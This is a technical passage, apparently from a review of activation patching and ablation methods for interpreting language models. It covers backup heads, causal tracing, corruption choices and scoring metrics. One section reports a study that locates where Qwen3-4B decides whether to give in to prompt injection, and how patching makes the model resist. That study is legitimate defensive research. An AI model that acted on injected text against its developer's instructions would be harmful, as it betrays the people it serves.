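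Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same components are removed from both. Removing voters 1 and 2 from the circuit of voters 1, 2 and 3 leaves one clean vote, so the circuit loses. Removing them from the full model leaves three, so the model still wins. This difference shows that the circuit is missing voters. Checking every removal quickly becomes impractical as circuits grow. Their 26-head circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

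### Backup components

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which take over copying the name when the name movers are disabled. They found these heads by ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average value rather than a value copied from another prompt.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups hide the name movers' contribution. Ablating the three main name movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A test of necessity therefore makes the name movers look almost dispensable, even though they contribute heavily to the output of the intact model.

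Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such cases as OR gates, but add that compensation is usually incomplete. In an earlier study of another language model, compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that level, patching would still detect the original component but would understate its importance.

The backups are harder to detect. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any test that examines one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore ranked heads by how much each head's effect grew when the name movers were removed. This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than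 chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

The label "backup" may cover several mechanisms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the name movers instead of averaging them out, and three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect as before. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether backups switch on at all. On their account, many of these components constantly push against the main signal, and removing the signal merely releases them. Deleting the signal can't distinguish the two accounts because it tests only one signal strength, so they varied the strength in steps. If a component switches on, its response should stay flat and then rise, but if it constantly opposes the signal, its response should follow a straight line.

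In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 neurons and similar units tested responded linearly, with a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 across models. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten testable heads responded in the same way, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components, although a gently curved response would also fit the data.

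### Sufficient without being necessary

Patching and ablation can disagree even if no component compensates for another. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simple model in which the sign of a score determines the decision:

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x).$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the activity of component $i$ on prompt $x$, $\beta_i$ is the effect of one unit of that activity on the score, and $s_0$ collects everything else. Patching component $i$ from donor $d$ into recipient $r$ changes the score by

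$$\beta_i\left(\alpha_i(d) - \alpha_i(r)\right),$$

while deleting it from the recipient run changes the score by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(r).$$

The first quantity depends on how much the component differs between the prompts, and the second depends only on the component's level in the recipient run, so neither limits the other.

Take two components with $\beta = 1$, each with activity 1 in the donor run and −0.5 in the recipient run, and let $s_0 = 0$. The donor's score is 2 and the recipient's is −1. Patching either component raises the recipient's score to 0.5 and flips the decision. Deleting either component raises the score only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. Patching either component is therefore sufficient to flip the recipient's decision, even though neither component is necessary to maintain it. Khemais shows that the same can happen with any larger number of components.

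The theorem assumes that the components' contributions add up, that deleting one leaves everything else unchanged, and that the score depends linearly on the residual stream. These assumptions fail when a later component reads the output of the deleted one. In 39 ablations of small trained transformers, Khemais found that the simple model's predictions were less accurate when these knock-on effects were larger (rank correlation −0.83).

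Deletion also differs from noising. In the example above, noising one component lowers the donor's score by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5. Denoising changes the score by the same amount, but only denoising flips the decision. A researcher who recorded only the decisions would report an OR gate in a network that merely adds. If $s_0$ were −1, the unpatched scores would be 1 and −2, and only noising would flip the decision, as in an AND gate.

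Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list, with questions in two formats. Patching the first layer's MLP from one format to the other gave a median recovery of 1.04 and flipped the answer in 85% of cases. After an edit to the weights at that site, the network still answered 57% of the recipient-format questions correctly. The edit removed only the main directions in which the two formats differed, so the result doesn't show that the network could do without the MLP.

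In *Beyond Importance*, Guo and Du (2026) use the disagreement between replacing a component's activation and setting it to zero to separate components that carry task content from those whose removal merely disrupts the computation. In GPT-2 small and a larger model, they found an early-layer channel for factual recall that standard importance scores underestimate.

### What running both directions adds

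Patching a component in both directions reveals AND and OR gates that patching in one direction would miss, but it requires one more patched run per prompt pair. It does not reveal majority votes or fully dormant backups. To find those, the researcher has to patch or remove groups of components.

It also doesn't make a whole-state patch at a complete layer boundary informative. The wiring there guarantees full success in both directions, and the interaction term is zero. Patching C likewise succeeds in both directions whether C computes AND, OR, a sum or a majority vote. At a single head, full success in both directions would be strong evidence that the behaviour depends on that head.

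## Whole-state patches across the layers and tokens of language models

Researchers don't know the circuit in a full-size language model in advance, so they usually begin with a sweep, patching the whole residual stream vector at one token position at each layer in turn. Many sweeps patch only the last position of the prompt. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reasons for this choice. The model produces the first token of its answer there, and prompts of different lengths may not line up at other positions. However, a patch at the last position after the final layer is guaranteed to succeed, so that part of the plot is known before the experiment is run.

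### A recovery of 1 at every layer

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) compares how models process right and wrong answers to the same question. Marín ran each of 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport twice, appending a single-token answer that was correct in one run and incorrect in the other. At each layer, Marín copied the incoming residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect run and measured how much the correct token's logit recovered.

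Under this protocol the two runs differ only in their last token. By the rule for single positions, recovery must then be 1 at every layer if the patch includes the appended token, and 0 if it covers only tokens of the question. Marín does not state which positions the patch covered, but reports these means and standard deviations across questions:

| Model | Middle layers | Late layers | Control questions |
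|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.01 ± 0.97 | −0.05 ± 0.95 | −0.03 ± 1.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 ± 0.97 | 0.16 ± 0.96 | 0.07 ± 1.00 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 1.13 ± 0.80 | 1.01 ± 0.89 | 1.38 ± 0.74 |

StableLM-2's mean recovery is near 1 at every layer, including the first, which is roughly what a correct patch of the appended token would produce. Marín excluded the model as a coding artefact, arguing that a patch at the input to the first layer cannot supply the later computation that produces the answer. But the later layers of the patched run carry out that computation themselves, and patching the appended token at the first layer amounts to retyping it. Marín also argued that recovery cannot legitimately exceed 1, which is true of this design but not of many others. It is the near-zero means of the other two models that look wrong, and Marín counts these as evidence against recall at a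 single layer.

The standard deviations are also a problem, because a guaranteed result doesn't vary from question to question. If the code had patched the appended token for some questions and missed it for others, the recoveries would be a mixture of 0s and 1s, whose standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. Every standard deviation in the table is larger than that. Rounding errors are far too small to explain the spread, unless the two unpatched runs gave the correct token almost the same logit, making the denominator of the recovery close to zero.

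The examples in the paper's appendix suggest another explanation. They are whole answers, such as "Acetaminophen" followed by a sentence about warfarin, against "Aspirin" followed by a different sentence. If the experiment used answers like these, the runs differed at many positions, and patching one position did not guarantee any particular recovery. Both answers end in a full stop, so the last token may even have been the same in both runs. Patching it at the first layer would then have had no effect, and StableLM-2 would be the anomaly. Marín's own diagnosis is that the code took StableLM-2's vectors from the wrong depth and inserted nearly finished vectors at every layer, which could well produce scattered recoveries around 1.

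Which model's results need explaining depends on the prompts: mainly LLaMA-2 and Mistral with single tokens, and StableLM-2 with whole answers. Marín has since corrected the patching code but has not rerun StableLM-2 with it. A rerun on single-token answers would easily settle the question, because a correct patch of the last position must give 1 at every layer of every model. Until then, the near-zero means are not evidence that factual recall is spread over many layers.

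Even if the single-token design worked as intended, it couldn't locate anything. A sweep over layers needs prompts that differ before the last position, so that the model has to move the difference there.

### The last layer as a ceiling

*Semantic Gravity Wells* does have such prompts. One asks for a one-word answer, and the other adds an instruction not to use a particular word, often the natural answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct avoids the forbidden word on some prompts and uses it on others. For 250 prompts, the study copied the vector at the last prompt position from the run without the instruction into the run with it, and measured the change in the forbidden word's probability.

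| Prompts on which the model | Layers 0–17 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obeyed | under 0.01 in size | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| used the word | under 0.01 in size | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The model's 28 layers are numbered from 0, so layer 27 is the last. A patch there gives the same next-token probabilities as the run without the instruction. The largest effect in the table, +0.38 at layer 27, is therefore just the average difference between the two unpatched runs, and any transformer with the same outputs would have produced it.

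The negative signs in the bottom row are also partly due to the choice of prompts. The study balanced the prompts by how probable the word was without the instruction, so its failures included prompts on which the word was unlikely until the instruction mentioned it. On those prompts, restoring the original output has to lower the word's probability.

The layer-27 value is still useful as a ceiling for the earlier layers. On prompts where the model followed the instruction, the patch after layer 26 had an effect of 0.24, or 63% of the 0.38 ceiling, and the patches after layers 24 and 25 reached at most 18%. The last two layers could therefore undo most of the patch's effect, presumably because their attention heads still attend to the instruction at earlier positions. On prompts where the model used the forbidden word, the effect was already at full size by layer 24, so the last three layers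 did little to reverse it. The model learned this difference between the two groups of prompts, since its architecture would also have allowed the opposite pattern.

Patching only a layer's attention output at the same position never changed the probability by more than 0.10. Attention could still cause the suppression, because the heads in layer 27 can attend to the instruction again after a patch at layer 26.

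The study also shows that checking code against a guaranteed result can miss a bug. In the first version, patches reused a stored state that earlier patches had altered. The layer-27 result could not have exposed this, because a patch after the last layer overwrites everything the altered state could have affected. The revised version checks that a run with no patch reproduces the original probability exactly.

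### Whole vectors against single components

A whole-state patch at a late layer replaces far more than that layer's own work. Adding up the layer equations for one position gives

$$x^{24} = x^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{24}\left(\text{attn}^{k} + \text{MLP}^{k}\right),$$

where $x^0$ is the embedding and the other terms are what each layer's attention heads and MLP added. Patching $x^{24}$ replaces the embedding and 48 component outputs at once.

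Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, compared such patches with patches of single terms. They studied prompt injection, in which text in a prompt tries to make a model abandon the instructions of its developer. Their recipients were runs in which the model gave in. At the last prompt token they inserted the average vector from runs in which it had resisted, then let the model write its answer. The score is the flip rate, the percentage of runs in which the model now resisted. The results for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, were:

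| Layer | Whole vector | Attention output only | MLP output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 24 | 90.5 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 28 | 89.3 | 7.1 | 21.4 |
| 32 | 85.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 36 | 88.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 |

At layer 24, patching attention or the MLP alone achieved 24% of the effect of the full patch (21.4 / 90.5). Wen and colleagues conclude that one can control the outcome at layer 24 but that the model does not compute it there, because the relevant signal arrives in the incoming stream. The table alone is not enough to establish this, since attention and the MLP might have a large effect only when patched together, which the study did not test. But the full sweep supports the conclusion, because flip rates start to climb steeply at layer 19, before layer 24 has added anything.

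The high value at layer 36, 88.1%, measures how often a changed first token was enough to change the rest of the answer. A patch after the final layer can influence only the first token of the answer. Every recipient also received the same average vector, so under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, every patched answer began with the same token.

This may explain an odd result from Wen and colleagues, who compared the average of resistant runs with a random vector of matched size on two public collections of attacks. At layer 24, the resistant average flipped 70% of runs in one collection and 66% in the other, while the random vector flipped 13% and 32%. At layer 36, both vectors flipped exactly 61% of runs in the first collection and 57% in the second. We would expect exact ties if both vectors selected the same first token, because the rest of each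 answer would then be identical.

Wen and colleagues also narrowed the patch at layer 24 by using principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They took the difference between the resistant average and the recipient's vector, and added only the part that lay along the top $k$ components:

| Components | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | all 2,560 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
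| Flip rate (%) | 33.3 | 45.2 | 63.1 | 81.0 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 90.5 |

They infer that the mechanism is compact. Some of this compactness comes from the donor. Let $\mu$ be the resistant average, $h_i$ the vector of recipient $i$, and $m$ the average of all recipients. The full patch adds

$$\mu - h_i = (\mu - m) + (m - h_i).$$

The first bracket is the same vector for every run, so a single direction covers it no matter how many dimensions the model uses to decide. The patch might have needed more components if each recipient had a different donor. Even so, the narrow patch could have failed. In a slightly different version of the experiment, patching eight principal components flipped 85.7% of runs, while patching a random eight-dimensional subspace, scaled to the same size of change, flipped 38.1%.

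Comparing models also requires measuring each flip rate against the ceiling, which is the rate the full patch reaches. Patching eight components achieved about 90% of the ceiling in both Qwen3-32B and the 4B model. The 32B model needed 64 components to reach a flip rate of 80%, against 8 for the 4B model, but this is weak evidence of a much larger mechanism because the full patch reached only 81.3% in the 32B model.

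### Peaks and plateaus

Layer 24 has the highest flip rate in this sweep, but the percentages fit a sample of 84 runs, in which case layers 24 and 28 would differ by only one run. Wen and colleagues note that the exact peak shifts by several layers when they reword the prompt, so they also report a window, the unbroken stretch of layers where the flip rate is at least 75% of its maximum. In their main test on Qwen3-4B, the window starts at layer 24 and extends to the last layer. The start of the window is the more informative number, because the network's architecture helps keep the flip rate high once the last position contains what the later layers need.

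In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) patched activations in small language models from sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", or the same sentence with "rejected", into a neutral sentence about the same program. For each prompt, the study recorded the layer where patching had the largest effect. These peaks were typically 53–66% of the way through the network for good news and 14–27% for bad news. Venkatesh concludes from the peaks alone that models process the two at different depths.

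How much this means depends on which positions the patch replaced, which the method description doesn't specify. If it replaced all of them, every layer would have had the same effect, and rounding error would have determined which layer had the peak. The largest effect for each prompt would also have equalled the gap between the two unpatched runs, so the two quantities would have been perfectly correlated across prompts. The reported correlations have absolute values between 0.11 and 0.68, so the patch probably didn't replace every position. But the location of a peak doesn't show whether the effect was concentrated near that layer or similar across many layers. If it was similar across many layers, a tiny difference can move the peak by ten layers. The full curves for good and bad news would be better evidence than the distribution of their peaks.

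### Does one successful patch show a concentrated mechanism?

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) patched between two models instead of two prompts. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains a distraction, in this case a hint suggesting a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The donor was a trained copy of Gemma-3-4B, and the recipient was the original model. Both read the same prompt with the hint. On prompts where the original model followed the hint and the trained copy did not, copying one residual stream vector after layer 26 recovered 78% of the trained copy's gain in accuracy. Gautam and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism is concentrated.

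This patch could have failed, because success is guaranteed only when the later layers are the same in both runs, and the training had changed the attention weights in every layer. The original model's remaining layers could still attend to the hint at earlier positions and might have changed the answer back. In most cases they didn't, so by layer 26 the last position contained most of what the original model needed to answer correctly.

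This result doesn't show that the correction is concentrated in a few components. The vector after layer 26 is a sum of contributions from all the layers before it, so if training had made a small change in each of 26 layers, the patch would have carried all 26 changes across together. The result does narrow down the depth by which the correction has reached the last position. Patching single heads or MLPs would be a better test of concentration, as long as groups of them were patched too.

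The 78% is the share of answers that flipped, because the group chose prompts on which the original model scored 0 and the trained copy scored 1, but it is easy to misread as a share of the effect on the logits. Suppose that on every prompt the correct answer trails the suggested one by 2 logits in the original model and leads by 2 in the trained copy. Any patch that recovers more than half of this 4-logit gap counts as a complete success, so patches that each recovered 60% of it would recover 100% of the accuracy.

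One comparison in the study is weaker evidence that the content of the patch matters than it seems. Donors trained on the wording of their answers, instead of on their internal activations, produced only marginal gains, but that training had hardly worked in this model. The donors still followed the hint, so they had no correct answer to pass on. The hint raised the rate of the suggested wrong answer by 0.520 before training and 0.524 after it, compared with 0.001 for the donor in the successful patch.

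Another of the group's experiments has a result that the wiring guarantees. To test whether the effect of training travels through the residual stream, they added the average change that training had caused to a component's output in the original model. They recorded the resulting shift $\delta$ in the stream at a later layer, then repeated the run and subtracted $\delta$ at that layer. If $r$ is the original vector there, the second run has

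$$(r + \delta) - \delta = r,$$

and from that point on it is identical to the original run, as long as the subtraction covers every position that the addition had changed. The subtraction removed essentially the whole effect for every kind of training they tried. It would have done so for any change whatever, including a random one, because later layers have no other source of information.

### Transitions between positions

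Sweeps are most informative when they follow a difference from one position to another. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) does this for three-digit addition in Llama-3-8B. The prompts have the form "Calculate: 347+125 = ", and the model writes the sum as a single token. Yan patched either the last position alone or all the other positions, and counted a patch as successful only if the model gave exactly the donor's sum.

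| Patch after layers | Last position only | All other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0.00 | about 0.99 |
| 17–32 | 1.00 | about 0.00 |

The model's architecture determines the results in all four corners of this table. The last token is the same in every prompt, so patching its embedding does nothing, and patching the other embeddings is equivalent to typing the donor's numbers. After layer 32, only the last position affects the model's prediction. The model had to learn to transfer information to the last position somewhere between these two points, but the architecture doesn't determine at what depth this happens or how gradually. If the model had moved the hundreds digit at layer 10 and the ones digit at layer 20, neither patch would have produced the donor's full sum in the layers between. The observed switch happens within a single layer, which rules out such a gradual transfer.

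Yan then tested the boundary by setting the output of all attention heads to zero from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy fell to about 0% when this started at layer 17, and stayed at 99.9% or higher when it started at layer 18. The agreement between the two experiments is good evidence that layer 17 is the last layer in which the model must move information between positions. Neither shows what information it moves. The last position might receive the finished sum, or partial results that later MLPs still have to combine, and the patch would transfer the donor's answer either way.

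The handover in *Deneb-Vritra* is slower. Patching the names in its prompts restored 0.90 of the preference for the correct description at layer 15, 0.56 at layer 16 and 0.17 at layer 20. Patching certain marker tokens restored less than 0.05 before layer 13 and more than half from layer 16. The markers may already have held information about the names when the early patches failed. In layers 13 to 16, the model copied name information to the markers again, so the wrong names from the recipient prompt overwrote the patch. A low value in a sweep can therefore mean either that the site never had the information or that later layers replaced it.

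Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced a handover with an intermediate stage in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Each image showed a row of panels, with a shape and a letter in each, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" The model's answer started with "Answer:", so it had to produce the letter at the colon. The donor and recipient had different images and questions, chosen so that copying a location, copying a request and copying a finished answer would each lead to a different letter.

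Patching the colon changed almost nothing up to layer 20, and from layer 30 the model gave the donor's letter in at least 95% of cases. Both results match what the architecture requires at the two ends of the network. From layer 23 to layer 29, the model instead gave the letter at the donor panel's position in the recipient's image, which was correct for neither prompt. At that depth, the colon evidently encoded the position of a panel, and later layers retrieved the letter at that position in the recipient's image. An ordinary recovery score would have missed this stage because it compares only the donor's and recipient's letters.

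The same kind of patch at the word "star" transferred the pointer weakly in layers 16 to 20. This suggests that the model finds the panel at the shape's name and then passes the pointer to the colon. But the sweep would look similar if the model computed the location separately at each position. To test this, Gandikota and colleagues identified 16 attention heads that seemed to carry the pointer to the colon. They made these heads read from the shape's name in a run with the donor's pointer, and left the rest of the recipient run unchanged. The answer moved to the donor's panel in 89.0% of cases. When they instead inserted the donor's pointer at the shape's name but let the 16 heads read the original values, the recipient's own answer returned in 99.8% of cases. Neither result would have occurred if the model had computed the location independently at the colon.

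In another sweep, a patch from one position changed the answer at three depths, but the position held different information at each. When several panels match, the model lists their letters separated by commas. The group took the vector at the comma after a donor's second letter, which came from panel 4, and copied it to the colon of a recipient that had not yet written any letters. Up to layer 7, the recipient skipped one matching panel, as if the comma indicated only that one letter had been written. In layers 13 to 18, it usually skipped two, the number the donor had written. At layer 20, it continued with the first match after panel 4 in 98.4% of cases.

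## How the corrupted input and the score change the result

A patch misses whatever its two prompts share, so the corrupted prompt determines what the experiment tests. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* started from "The number of a's in apple is" and replaced either the word "apple" with "ada" or the letter "a" with "p". Both changes raise the correct count from one to two, but the first traces how the model handles the word and the second traces how it handles the letter it has to count.

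If corrupting the prompt doesn't change the answer, a patch has nothing to recover in the output score. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, can generate corrupted prompts automatically. It warns users who try to locate components with a paraphrase or an added distracting sentence, because neither changes the answer.

### One sentence, several contrasts

Heimersheim and Nanda list the options for corrupting the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The clean prompt has John, Mary and John in its three name positions.

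| Names in the corrupted prompt | Expected answer | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | which names occur |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | the recipient's name and position |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | the recipient's name only |
| John, Mary, Alice | John or Mary | whether a name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Alice or Bob | everything the task depends on |

The second and third rows have the same answer but isolate different information. In the clean prompt, the answer is the second name. In "John, Mary, Mary" the answer is the first name, so patching can detect a head that encodes only the answer's position. In "Mary, John, Mary" the answer is still the second name, so such a head has the same output in both runs and patching it has no effect. To trace position alone, a researcher could use "Mary, John, John", but the answer is then Mary in both runs,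 so the score would have to be something inside the model, such as a later head's attention to each name.

Zhang and Nanda patched each attention head in GPT-2 small on 500 such sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0.

| Change to the clean prompt | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
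|---|---|---|
| second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| first "John" and "Mary" become random names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which copy the answer to the output. The first contrast misses two of them. The second finds all three but none of the earlier heads that direct their attention, probably because the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary", so restoring one of those earlier heads can only direct attention to a wrong name. A researcher who used only one of these contrasts would have reported part of the circuit as the whole.

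### A number replaced by noise or by another number

Random noise differs from the original input in many more ways than a different name does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared the two kinds of corruption on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100. GPT-2 small tends to continue these prompts with a somewhat larger number. For each of the model's 144 heads, they changed only the head's input, either by adding noise to the number's embedding or by using a prompt with another number. Without any intervention, the model put 88.1% of its probability on numerical completions.

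| Head changed | Numerical completions with noise | With another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| all heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The group speculates that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Corrupting that token with noise destroys this information, but replacing it with another number preserves it. These two heads are therefore false positives under noise if the aim is to find heads that use the number's value.

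Using another number can have a larger effect than noise, though. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues changed all the heads and compared only the probabilities of numerical completions, the divergence from the original model was 0.883 with noise and 3.393 with another number. Noise mostly made the model stop predicting numbers, while replacement made it predict different ones. The group adds that, without knowing the true mechanism, nobody can say for certain which method represents the heads involved more accurately.

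### Causal tracing and the search for facts

The best-known early patching study also used noise. In 2022, Meng and colleagues wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They called their method causal tracing. It requires three runs of the same prompt:

1. A clean run, in which they saved the hidden states.
2. A corrupted run, in which they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings.
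3. A run with the same noise, in which they restored one hidden state to its clean value and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 points lost. The group then restored MLP or attention outputs instead of whole states. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once and plotted the result at the window's middle layer. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs this way recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

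Another of their experiments provides better evidence than these peaks. They restored a hidden state at the subject but kept the MLP outputs there frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. Freezing attention did not cause this change. This suggests that the early states have their effect through the middle-layer MLPs, and the experiment could easily have shown otherwise.

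Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and retrieve them at the last token of the subject. They supported this with ROME, an editing method that writes a new fact into the weights of one of these MLPs.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where editing works, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

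This test had little variation for tracing to predict, because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the group repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. The link was strongest when the edit had to produce the correct answer from a noisy subject, which is the situation tracing creates.

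Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong, because it measures where the model's activations carry information about a fact, and the best place to change the fact may be elsewhere. But if the two places can differ, a successful edit doesn't confirm that tracing found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a more extreme example, in which optimised edits at random locations changed a model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

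### Noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on five tasks. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of equal-length prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about a temple in Kyoto. In the year task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 45. The table covers every task except the name task, and its rows about heads use the logit difference.

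| Task and model | Noise | Token replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall, GPT-2 XL | clear MLP peak around layer 16, two to five times as high | no clear peak |
| Addition and subtraction, GPT-J | weaker peak | peak up to four times as sharp |
| Multiplication, GPT-J | nearly the same | nearly the same |
| Years, GPT-2 small | 5 helpful heads, 3 harmful | 5 helpful heads, 3 of them shared with noise |
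| Python documentation, a 4-layer model | many scattered heads | a shorter list |

Two heads in the Python task, 3.0 and 3.6, appeared under both corruptions and all three scores the researchers tried. An earlier study had found that these heads copy the answer directly. Such agreement is more convincing than a tall peak under one setting.

In the name task, Zhang and Nanda checked whether noise disrupts the model's normal operation. On clean prompts, the name movers give an average attention weight of 0.58 to the correct name. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved as usual, with the two names' roles exchanged. With noise, the heads gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers gave a recovery of 1.04 under replacement but only 0.49 under noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful under some scores,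 although this head helps by detecting the repeated name.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They suspect that the noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training, and they recommend token replacement where suitable words exist. The result also depends on the size of the noise. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation instead of three barely affected the answer, so patching had almost nothing to restore.

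This evidence doesn't prove that the factual recall peak under noise is an artefact. Both paired prompts name a landmark, so replacing one subject with the other can't reveal computation that only identifies the subject as a landmark. Such computation may account for some of the extra height under noise. Similarly, heads 5.6 and 6.1 appeared only when noise hid the fact that a token was a number.

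### Single layers against windows

Meng and colleagues' MLP peak also depends on patching several layers together. To measure how much, Zhang and Nanda patched each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL separately, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of patching those layers together. Using noise to corrupt the input and probability as the score, as in the original study, they found that the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15.

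They suggest two reasons why patching a window of layers can have a larger effect than patching one. After a single MLP is patched, the next few can still add corrupted information, whereas patching a window prevents this. The layers in a window may also have a large effect together that none has alone. If five layers formed an AND gate, for example, only a window covering all five would have any effect. The plot would then show a spike at the middle layer, even though that layer is no more important than the other four.

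Scoring by probability can inflate a peak even if the layers don't interact. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one trails by 4 logits in the corrupted run, so its probability is 1.8%. Restoring a middle layer adds 1 logit, and restoring any other layer adds 0.5.

| Layers restored | Gain in logits | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| one middle layer | 1 | 2.9 points |
| one other layer | 0.5 | 1.1 points |
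| five middle layers | 5 | 71.3 points |
| five other layers | 2.5 | 16.4 points |

Measured in logits, the middle layers have twice the effect of the others, both for single layers and for windows. In probability, the ratio is 2.6 for single layers and 4.3 for windows. Patching the five middle layers together changes the probability by almost five times the sum of their individual effects (71.3 against 14.7 percentage points), although their contributions to the logits are additive.

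Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and treating any result from a window of layers as an effect of the whole window. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* still restores several layers at once because, as in Meng and colleagues' work, restoring a single layer has too little effect.

### Probability against logit difference

Changing the score can move an effect from one token to another even when the patches stay the same. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

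| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When researchers score patches by probability, patching the last subject token has by far the largest effect, whether they corrupt the input with noise or by replacing tokens. With the logit difference, that token's advantage is small for token replacement and disappears for noise. The claim that the model retrieves facts mainly at the last subject token therefore depends partly on the choice of score.

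Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In the name task, replacing the second "John" reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head counted as harmful only if its effect was below −0.027, so head 11.10, at −0.022, went undetected, although the logit difference revealed it clearly. Replacing all three names reduced the probability to 0.0005, and neither harmful head was detectable.

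The underlying problem is saturation. The same change in logits can have a large or tiny effect on a probability, depending on where it starts. With two possible answers, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference gives these results:

| Logit difference before and after | Gain in probability | Gain in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | 4.1 points | 1.96 |
| −1 to 1 | 46.2 points | 1.00 |
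| 4 to 6 | 1.6 points | 0.02 |

The log probability reflects the component's effect well while the answer is unlikely, but it saturates once the answer is nearly certain. The component's logit difference score is 2 in every row.

### Thresholds, damage and bad baselines

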